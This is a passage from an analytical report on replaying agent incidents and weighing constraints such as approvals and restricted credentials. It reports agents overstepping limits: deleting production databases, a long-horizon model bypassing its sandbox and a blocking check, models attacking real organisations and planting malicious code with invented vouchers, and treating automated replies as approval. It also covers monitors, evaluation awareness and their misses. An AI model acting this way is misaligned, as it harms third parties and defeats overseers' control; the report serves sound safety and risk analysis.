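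Repeated reports of one cause can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose all three deletions happened in the same project, where a configuration file labelled the live database as a test copy. The team then has one independent event instead of three. The mean rate at which such causes appear is 1.5 ÷ 4,000, or about 3.8 per 10,000. At that rate, a test of 5,000 runs has a 15% chance of being clean, so most of the apparent conflict disappears. Tang and colleagues found that all seven kinds of failure they studied clustered within repositories, and they suggest that such problems persist until somebody fixes the source. Until the team corrects the label, the risk is far higher than average in that project and may be lower than average in the others.

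Pooling results from different model versions also causes problems. Suppose the three violations all came from 3,000 sessions with an older model, and the newer one has run 1,000 sessions without any. The pooled rate of 8.8 per 10,000 describes neither model. The newer model may be no safer, since even at the older model's mean rate of about 11.7 per 10,000, it would have a 31% chance of completing 1,000 sessions without a violation.

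Public logs are little help in comparing models. The logs that Tang and colleagues used don't always record the model, and where they do, nearly 95% of the annotated responses came from Claude models. Voria and colleagues advise teams to recheck compliance when they switch agents, because compliance may depend on the combination of agent and context file. The team can still use its older sessions by weighting them, as it did with the test runs. At a weight of 0.5, the 3,000 older sessions count as 1,500 and their three violations as 1.5, so the estimated violation rate for the newer model is (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ (1,000 + 1,500), or 8 per 10,000 sessions.

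## Reproducing incidents under test conditions

When test results conflict with incident records, a replay can help a team find out why. The team recreates the situation in which the agent failed and runs the agent many times, changing one factor while keeping the others the same.

### From an incident to an experiment

Suppose that an agent deleted a production database although its context file told it not to, and that the team saved the full log. The team could then proceed as follows:

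1. Choose the starting point. A replay from the user's first message covers the whole path to the failure. A replay from just before the deletion keeps the earlier conversation and lets the model produce only the next steps.
2. Rebuild the state at that point, including unsaved changes to files, the context file, the harness settings and the versions of the model and harness. Replace the database with a copy, and the credential with one that has the same rights over the copy and nothing else.
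3. Define the failure before the first run, in a form that a program can check, such as a missing table.
4. Run the unchanged situation many times. The share of runs that fail is the baseline.
5. Change one factor and run it as many times again. Alternate between the original and the changed version, so that an unannounced update to the model affects both.
6. Report the counts for every version, including runs in which the agent never came near the decision.

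Small differences take a lot of runs to detect. A team needs about 200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of telling a 20% failure rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 runs of each. Starting each run close to the deletion usually makes failures more frequent, so the team needs fewer runs, but those runs can't show how the agent got into that position.

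| Factor changed | What a difference in the failure rate shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule removed | The rule affects what the agent does here | Whether it has any effect elsewhere |
| Rule reworded | The wording was part of the problem | Whether the new wording works in other situations |
| More work before the same decision | The agent behaves differently late in a long run | Whether the length or the content of the extra work mattered |
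| Narrower access | The original access made the damage possible | Whether the agent would find another route, given more time |
| Different model | The models differ in this situation | Which model is safer overall |

Removing the rule may not change how often the agent deletes the table. If the agent almost never deletes the table in either version, it probably doesn't need the rule. If it often deletes the table in both, it is ignoring the rule.

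Comparing long sessions with short ones can mislead, because a longer session gives the agent more opportunities to fail even if the rule influences it as much as before. Testers can avoid this problem by adding work before a single fixed decision.

The PocketOS agent had a rule about destructive git commands, but none that clearly covered a storage volume. An investigator with the session log could replay the session with the original rule, with no rule, and with a rule that explicitly covers volumes. If the agent kept the volume only under the explicit rule, the deletion would be largely due to the original rule's wording. If it deleted the volume in all three replays, rewriting the rule would be a poor remedy.

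Changing one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose either a misleading database label or a very long session is enough to make an agent delete a table, and the original session had both. The agent still deletes the table if the team corrects only the label or shortens only the session, so each factor looks harmless. The team finds the causes only by changing both together.

The failure rate in replays does not measure how often the agent fails in use, because the team chose a situation in which it had already failed. As a hypothetical example, if the agent fails in 30% of replays and the situation arises in one out of 1,000 sessions, it would cause about three failures per 10,000 sessions.

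### When the failure does not recur

A replay without a failure does not disprove an incident confirmed in the log. An agent with a 1% chance of failing from a given starting point will complete 100 replays without a failure 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The reconstruction may also omit something that mattered, such as a temporary network error. The provider may have withdrawn the original model, or the model may recognise the replay as a test and behave differently.

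Replays without a failure are evidence against the claim that the situation makes failure likely. After 100 such replays, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, but only for the situation as the team rebuilt it. A failure that recurs is more informative because the team can compare other runs with it.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI used its own incidents in this way with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited, monitored use inside the company. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

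In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, bypassing its sandbox restrictions to do so. It took an hour to find a way, so a half-hour test would probably have recorded no violation. In another case, the model worked around an automatic check that had blocked it, and wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so. Those statements are better evidence of intent than the confessions at PocketOS and Replit.

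OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and reports that training the model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, rather than each action separately, and can pause the session and alert the user. Users also gained better ways to inspect what the model had done.

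To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. In the several weeks before the July post, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

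This is a sensible sequence, but OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, how often it repeated each one, or what share of misaligned actions the safeguards caught before and after the change. OpenAI notes that a replay will not always produce the same misaligned action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Replays in which the model behaved well don't show what the monitor can catch, so a useful catch rate would count only those in which the model attempted a misaligned action. The weeks without an incident after access resumed are equally hard to interpret without the number of sessions.

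The severity ratings should also be checked. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. A team that scores only the outcome would count this as harmless, so it should also record what the agent attempted.

Another difficulty is that a model trained on past incidents may learn to avoid those particular failures without becoming more reliable in general, and replaying the same incidents would not reveal this. Replaying only incidents kept out of training would be a fairer test. OpenAI reports that improvement on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is the right thing to check, but it publishes no figures for that either.

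### Replaying ordinary conversations

A team can estimate how often a fault occurs in use by replaying a random sample of sessions instead of only those that went wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does this with ChatGPT conversations from an existing OpenAI model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have a new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for the new model. After its release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

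The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with an existing OpenAI test made of prompts that had caused misconduct before. They looked at nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, which gave 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

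The existing test made six errors, three of them on extremist content. It recorded no failures in that category for any of the four models, so it could not detect a change, even though the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

OpenAI registered predictions for only one model, GPT-5.4, which accounts for 4 of the 13 cases. The other nine are retrospective. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but the new forecasts were still blind, since Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

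They also did not beat a simple baseline that assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison is tilted in the simulation's favour, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on large changes, and nobody knows in advance which changes will be large. The comparison with the existing test narrowly favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmatory because they corrected errors after seeing the outcomes.

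OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15. According to the summary, the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. It also predicted a fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate more than tripled. The forecast for lying about tools was much better, at 198 against an actual 207.

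To locate the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its actual use. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference in the rates had to come from the test environment. Without the environment's effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Before relying on a replay of an incident, any team can run a similar check by using the original model to replay sessions in which nothing went wrong. If the agent's ordinary behaviour looks different in these replays, the reconstruction is probably at fault.

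OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Outsiders, who lack the private conversations, can use public ones, though less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

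### Simulating the tools

The main forecasts exclude OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and cover only one reply at a time. An agent's session is harder to replay because it may contain hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files, services and errors that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. When the simulator had no help, GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated continuations side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose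 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result is impressive, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the researchers adjusted the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. An engineer who knew the systems might still notice mistakes. The original session also helps less when the agent takes a different path, as it often will when an incident is replayed with a new rule or a narrower credential. The simulator then has to guess what would have happened. For a database deletion, testing on a real copy of the database is safer than relying on a model's guess.

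### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished run and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors searched the working model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any thoughts about oversight. The table shows a selection of the results.

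| Source of the runs | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows how recognisable the tests are, not how often the model noticed while working. GPT-5.2 identified every SWE-Bench run as a test when asked, but it never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning during those runs. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A replay of a real session avoids many of these cues because it keeps the original file names, half-finished work and vague requests.

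Although people usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, an agent that thinks nothing is real may also do things in a test that it would not do in ordinary use. The measured violation rate can therefore be too high as well as too low. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its actions would amount to a real attack, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and continued, while a newer research model stopped.

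### 122 runs with live internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. It was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks, and had given them access to the real internet so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

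These runs belonged to a test, but a test of hacking ability and not of whether agents stay within their limits. The failures were therefore incidents, with the unusual advantage of a known exposure:

10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%

The average combines models with very different rates. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The resulting rates are shown below.

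| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |

The intervals understate the uncertainty because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

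The 8.2% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, to see the models' full abilities. With those filters on, an agent might have made the same decisions, but the filters could have stopped it from carrying them out. The task was also to break into a network, which few users ask for, and open internet access made real targets available. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended limits, but agents also went outside those limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the missing filters and open network.

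The 8.2% figure also doesn't measure disobedience, because the instructions didn't clearly rule out the behavior. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI acknowledges that it gave no specific instruction against using the open internet or deceiving people. A replay with such an instruction would show how much difference it makes.

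Such a figure can change enormously depending on which runs count as exposure. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic found its three cases in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Most of those runs presumably took place in sealed environments and so don't count as exposure, which means the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's models were thousands of times safer than the ones AISI tested.

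### A test built from the incidents

AISI then turned these incidents, and similar ones at AI companies, into a controlled test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. The cyber classifiers were again off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

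AISI also varied the wording of the instructions. Help Net Security reports that one version limited Astra to a list of local systems, but that Astra still sometimes completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Unclear instructions therefore cannot account for all of the behaviour. AISI's main reservation about the results is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

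The simulated user is another weakness. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused, so the test may overstate how often attacks would happen under supervision. But an agent working overnight may get no better answer, which makes the test more realistic for unattended work.

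Such rates also depend on how the behaviour is defined. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs in an earlier set of AISI's cyber tests. Cheating in those tests meant any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action in pursuit of the goal, which covers much more than a completed supply-chain attack. The 12.6% and the 6.3% can therefore both be accurate, and the difference between them is not evidence that Sol had improved.

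OpenAI's own simulation ranks the two newer models in the opposite order. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that it replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra may be more reliable than Sol for everyday programming but more dangerous when its task is to break into something. A company whose agents fix code should give more weight to OpenAI's comparison, while allowing for OpenAI's interest in the result, but a company that uses agents for security testing has more reason to worry about AISI's.

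## Deciding whether to enforce a constraint

Whether to enforce a constraint depends on the failure rate, how much harm each loss does, how many losses the constraint would prevent, and how much of a burden it would add. Permanent damage in 5.3 of every 10,000 sessions may justify an approval step when a business depends entirely on its live database, but the same failure rate may not matter on a test site that an engineer can rebuild in minutes.

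### The break-even rate

On average, an enforced constraint pays for itself when

exposure × violation rate × share prevented × loss per event > cost of the constraint

Exposure and cost must cover the same period, such as a month. Exposure times the violation rate gives the expected number of losses, and the other two terms convert that number into the money the constraint would save. Nuclear engineers similarly divide risk into the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend adapting that approach to agents.

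The drawbacks of enforcing a constraint include delay, lost work and upkeep. People spend time reviewing commands, and the agent spends time waiting for them. The constraint can block actions by mistake and prevent the agent from doing some tasks at all. It also has to be adjusted as the agent's tasks change, which can take considerable work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

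Dividing both sides by everything except the violation rate gives the break-even rate:

break-even rate = cost ÷ (exposure × share prevented × loss per event)

The team then needs only good reason to believe that the violation rate is above or below this threshold, not a precise estimate of it.

The rate and the loss must describe the same event. Most of the broken rules in Tang and colleagues' logs only caused developers some extra work, so multiplying their rate by the cost of a lost database would give a figure that is far too high. For permanent loss, the right rate is 5.3 per 10,000, which covers damage that was hard to reverse. That rate includes mistakes that broke no rule, but a constraint can stop those too.

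### A worked example

Suppose ten engineers each run ten agent sessions per working day, or 2,000 a month. Their agent can delete production data, and they are considering an approval step. The costs are invented:

- Each loss costs $20,000.
- The approval step prevents 90% of losses.
- Each session needs three approvals, and each approval takes 20 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

At the field rate, the team would expect about 1.07 losses a month. The approval step would prevent 0.96 of them, saving about $19,200. The approvals would take 33 hours and cost about $3,300. The break-even rate is

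3,333 ÷ (2,000 × 0.9 × 20,000) = 0.000093, or about 0.9 per 10,000 sessions

The interval around the field rate is 2.7 to 9.6 per 10,000, so even its lower end is about three times the break-even rate. On these assumptions, the approval step is worth having.

If the engineers can restore deleted data for $500, the same approval step saves only about $480 a month and still costs $3,300, so it isn't worth having. The break-even rate rises to 37 per 10,000, far above the interval.

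This reversal depends on small losses being as rare as large ones. In the logs, damage that was easy to undo occurred about 660 times per 10,000 sessions. If the approvals also prevented 90% of that damage, they would save more than they cost whenever the average case cost more than about $28. But some of that damage probably comes from ordinary edits, which would not trigger an approval step for risky commands.

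The table varies the assumptions. In the third row, reviewers refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The last two rows replace the approval step with a restricted credential that takes two hours of upkeep a month and also prevents 90% of losses.

| Constraint | Loss per event | Saved per month | Cost per month | Break-even per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
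| Approval, 90% prevented | $20,000 | $19,200 | $3,300 | 0.9 |
| Approval, 90% prevented | $500 | $480 | $3,300 | 37 |
| Approval, 13.6% prevented | $20,000 | $2,900 | $3,300 | 6.1 |
| Restricted credential | $20,000 | $19,200 | $200 | 0.06 |
| Restricted credential | $500 | $480 | $200 | 2.2 |

The share of violations a constraint prevents matters as much as the violation rate, and teams are more likely to guess the share than the rate. If human reviewers enforce the constraint but are inattentive, a large monthly gain becomes a small loss, even when each deletion costs $20,000.

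The example also leaves out lost work. Ten engineers at $100 an hour cost about $160,000 a month, so the first row's gain of $15,900 would disappear if interruptions reduced their output by a tenth. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, submit about 25% more pull requests. Taken at face value, that means prompts reduce output by a fifth (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25). But Anthropic is promoting auto mode, the teams that adopted it may have been more productive already, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value. A team considering frequent approvals should measure the effect on its own work.

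### When one incident is enough

Suppose the same team ran 24,000 sessions in a year and had one loss of $20,000. With the Jeffreys prior, its mean loss rate is 1.5 ÷ 24,000, or about 0.6 per 10,000 sessions. At that rate, a constraint that prevents 90% of losses saves about $2,250 a month. This is less than the approval step costs but 11 times the cost of the restricted credential. The team can therefore restrict the credential after one incident, without waiting for a better estimate.

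A higher loss per event strengthens the case for the constraint. At $2 million per event, the break-even rate for the approval step falls to about one in a million sessions. By the rule of three, the team would need about 3.2 million clean runs to show that its agent's rate was lower. No test the team could afford would justify leaving the constraint out. The calculation also uses averages, so it understates the constraint's value to a company that would not survive its first loss. Such a company should accept a constraint that costs more than the expected saving, much as people buy insurance.

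To judge whether the constraint would have prevented the damage, the team also needs to know how the damage happened, but not why the model chose the action. After the PocketOS incident, for example, Railway could add a delay to its API route without determining whether the agent had guessed wrongly, misread its task or ignored a rule, because the delay lets customers undo a deletion in any of those cases.

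One incident is enough to justify a constraint when the harm is severe or hard to reverse, it is clear how the harm could happen, and the constraint has few drawbacks. If one of these conditions isn't met, the case for the constraint must be stronger on the others. For example, preventing a very severe loss can justify a constraint with major drawbacks.

### When to measure first

Measurement is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. In the first row of the table, every rate in the field interval leads to the same decision, so narrowing the interval would not change it. In the third row, the break-even rate of 6.1 falls inside the interval, so that team should measure before it decides. It would probably learn more from testing its reviewers with a few harmless fake commands than from logging another 20,000 sessions.

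The usual reasons to wait before enforcing a constraint are that the harm is reversible and the constraint is burdensome. For example, version control can undo a bad edit, and it would take a lot of time to review every edit for breaches of a rule like VS Code's, where compliance depends on the purpose of the edit. Another reason to wait is that the cause of the harm is disputed and the proposed constraint would address only one of the possible causes.

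Waiting for more measurements also costs the team in the first row about $15,900 a month in expected savings. A team that can easily switch a constraint on and off could enforce it now, measure its effect, and remove it if it isn't worth the trouble.

### Case reports in medicine

Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades, and have often withdrawn drugs on the strength of case reports, without a measured rate of harm. They have often been slow to act, however. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson found a median gap of six years between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Regulators also reached different decisions about the same drugs. Of the 462 products, 43 left the market worldwide and 179 in only one country. Onakpoya and colleagues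 attribute the delays and discrepancies partly to the difficulty of establishing that a drug caused a reaction. They recommend starting formal studies sooner, and suggest temporary suspensions or restrictions. They don't assess whether each withdrawal was right.

Acting on reports can go wrong if nobody follows them up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for later studies of 56 suspected reactions to 24 drugs. Other researchers had picked out these reactions because they made up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Loke and colleagues found no study confirming any of the reactions, and one that found no link. The other 55 may still be real, because nobody seems to have tested them properly. Earlier work by the same group followed 63 published case reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 had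 received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies had supported three.

*Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do* (2011) defends case reports against earlier criticism, arguing that they exist to generate signals and do so efficiently. That is a fair reason to collect them, but somebody still has to investigate the signals. A team that adds a constraint after one incident should therefore set a date to check whether it is still needed. Otherwise it may stay in place for years without anyone learning whether it ever prevented anything.

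Agent incidents differ from drug case reports in several ways, some of which favour acting sooner. Withdrawing a drug takes it away from every patient it helps, whereas restricting an agent's credential removes one ability and leaves the agent working. The cause of an agent incident can also be clearer, because a server log can show exactly which command deleted a table, while a patient who falls ill after taking a drug may have fallen ill anyway. Acting on a single agent incident can therefore be less disruptive and better supported by evidence than withdrawing a drug on a single case report.

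Other differences between drugs and agents are reasons for caution. A drug's chemistry stays the same, while an agent may change with every new model or harness, so an old incident can become irrelevant. Withdrawing a drug also reliably prevents further reactions in the patients who would have taken it. An agent that meets a constraint may find another way to do the same damage, so it is much harder to predict what share of the damage the constraint will prevent.

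### Clearer instructions, further training and less delegation

The same calculation applies to other responses to an incident, such as rewriting an instruction, which may take an hour. If the rewrite prevented half the losses in the worked example, it would save about $10,700 a month for almost nothing, so it makes sense to try this whatever else the team does. With fewer losses left to prevent, the approval step would still save about $9,600 a month and cost $3,300. It would stop paying for itself only if the new instruction prevented more than about 83% of losses.

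Precise wording made a large difference when Yang and colleagues quoted a project's disclosure rule to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but almost none with a ban on AI contributions. A team can't tell in advance how much precise wording will help, and finding out through a deletion would be damaging.

Training can reduce the number of attempts, which no external constraint does by itself. OpenAI, for instance, trained its long-horizon model to remember instructions better. But a company that uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, and has to wait for a new version that may not be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had improved in calibration and safety but not in consistency, and suggest that developers had trained only for the first two. This suggests that training works when developers aim it at a particular fault, and gives their customers a reason to test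 each new version.

A team can also give the agent less to do. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, in which nobody does. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful with that review but unacceptable without it. For example, the agent could write a database change for an engineer to run, which would keep much of the benefit. Delegating less is most useful where no credential or filter can enforce the rule, but the team gives up some or all of the time the agent would have saved.

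Good backups reduce the cost of a loss rather than its frequency. In the worked example, a backup that cut the loss from $20,000 to $500 would save about $20,900 a month, more than the approval step does. With that backup in place, the approval step would cost more than it saved. Rabanser and colleagues call rollback especially important when nobody checks the agent's work. But the backup has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the automatic snapshots at DataTalks.Club.

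### Constraints on a misaligned model

In his response to OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the new safeguards work mostly by catching attempts to get around restrictions, without changing what leads the model to try. He accepts constraints as one layer of defence, and he praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened.

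He doubts that a model that spends an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox has simply forgotten its instructions. In his view, "Goals are trumping instructions." If so, training the model to remember its instructions would help only a little. A more capable model would also find holes that its developers had not imagined, and one that could keep trying would learn what the monitor misses. He says that developers who fix each hole as it appears, without correcting the motive, are "sitting on a time bomb". He suggests that it may sometimes be right to abandon a training run and start again, though he admits this looks like an unreasonably high bar at present.

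Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager to finish the task, it makes an honest mistake, a hostile instruction has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action is a defence in all four cases.

Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree partly over what "misaligned" means. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it uses a credential it happened to find, and keeps "misaligned" for an agent with a goal of its own. Mowshowitz calls a model misaligned if it circumvents restrictions to complete a user's task. Anthropic also assumes in its reply that the block holds, while Mowshowitz argues that it will hold less often as models improve. In the decision rule, the share of events prevented may therefore fall over time, perhaps from 90% to 50%, while the loss per event rises as agents gain access to more valuable systems.

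A company that uses agents can't change the model's motives, and a weaker constraint may still be worth having, so this objection doesn't justify leaving the constraint out. It does justify retesting the constraint with each new model and recording blocked attempts as well as completed ones. If a team counts only deletions that succeed, a good constraint will make the agent look reliable, and the team may then give the agent more access. Mowshowitz's argument applies more strongly to developers, who can change the model. Fewer incidents are weak evidence of a better model if the number of attempts has not fallen too.

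### Approvals that people stop reading

Three approvals a session comes to 30 a day for each engineer in the worked example, and people may stop reading prompts that they see so often. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 17%, the approval step would save about $3,600 a month, barely more than it costs. At 5%, it would save about $1,100 and lose money. The study measured fatigue within one session, so it doesn't show whether engineers' attention recovers overnight.

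Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. A team that assumes its approval step covers every session may therefore be relying on a constraint that many of its engineers have disabled.

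Asking for approval less often should help. Suppose the harness required approval only for commands that delete production data, and this happened in one session out of 100. The 20 approvals a month would cost about $11, so the step would pay for itself even if reviewers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. Reviewers might also consider a rare, serious request more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

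### Official guidance in 2026

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents. The advice, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), says organisations should give an agent only the access its task requires, and never broad or unrestricted access. For high-impact actions, it recommends just-in-time credentials, which an agent receives only when it needs them. Its checklist of prerequisites adds that credentials should expire when the job is complete.

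The agencies want a person to approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should base this decision on each action's impact, likelihood and reversibility, which roughly correspond to the loss and the violation rate in the decision rule. The agencies also ask for explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside hard constraints, so they don't treat clear instructions and enforcement as substitutes for each other.

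After the PocketOS incident, the security advisory firm IANS gave similar advice. Its *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) recommends basing approvals on the damage an action could do, not on the type of task. PocketOS shows why, since the agent's task was routine by Crane's account. IANS also recommends writing down the most destructive thing each agent can do without approval, which a team can do in an afternoon without knowing the agents' failure rates.

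The joint guidance is stricter about delegation. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude any coding agent that can change a live database. Yet they also explain how to supervise the deletion of critical records, which suggests that they expect some organisations to go further. The scenarios in the guidance are hypothetical, and it gives no failure rates or costs, so a team can't use it to judge when an extra approval is worth the delay. The agencies justify their caution partly by saying that agent testing is immature. Until testing improves, they advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

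In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a single news report from the day before. ABC News had described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The agency advised people to have a human review and approve what agents do, particularly where other users may be affected. It didn't need a failure rate, because it was repeating advice from May and using the incident to illustrate it.

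The person who lost a place on the waiting list had not chosen to use an agent, and the agent's user would not count that person's loss when weighing costs and benefits. The same was true of the rental customers who arrived to collect cars that PocketOS's clients had no record of. A company that counts only its own losses will set the break-even rate too high and omit constraints that would be worth their cost if it counted everyone's losses.

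## Choosing a constraint and testing it

A team has to choose a constraint that fits how the damage would happen. For example, a backup can restore a table that an agent deletes, but it doesn't help if the agent publishes a password.

### What each constraint stops and misses

| Constraint | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credential | Any command outside the account's rights, however worded | Harm within those rights; other credentials on the machine | Setting up the rights and adjusting them as tasks change |
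| Separate environment | Damage to live data during development | An agent that finds a way into production; tasks that need production access | Running a second copy of the system |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Overwritten or leaked data; deletion routes without the delay | Storage, and slower removal of data that really should go |
| Independent backup | Permanent loss of anything saved before the last backup | Later work, leaked data and the hours spent restoring | Storage and regular practice restores |
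| Command rule | Commands that match a pattern | The same act in other words or inside a script | False blocks and upkeep |
| Approval step | Actions that the reviewer refuses | Dangerous actions that look routine or reach a tired reviewer | The reviewer's time and the agent's waiting |
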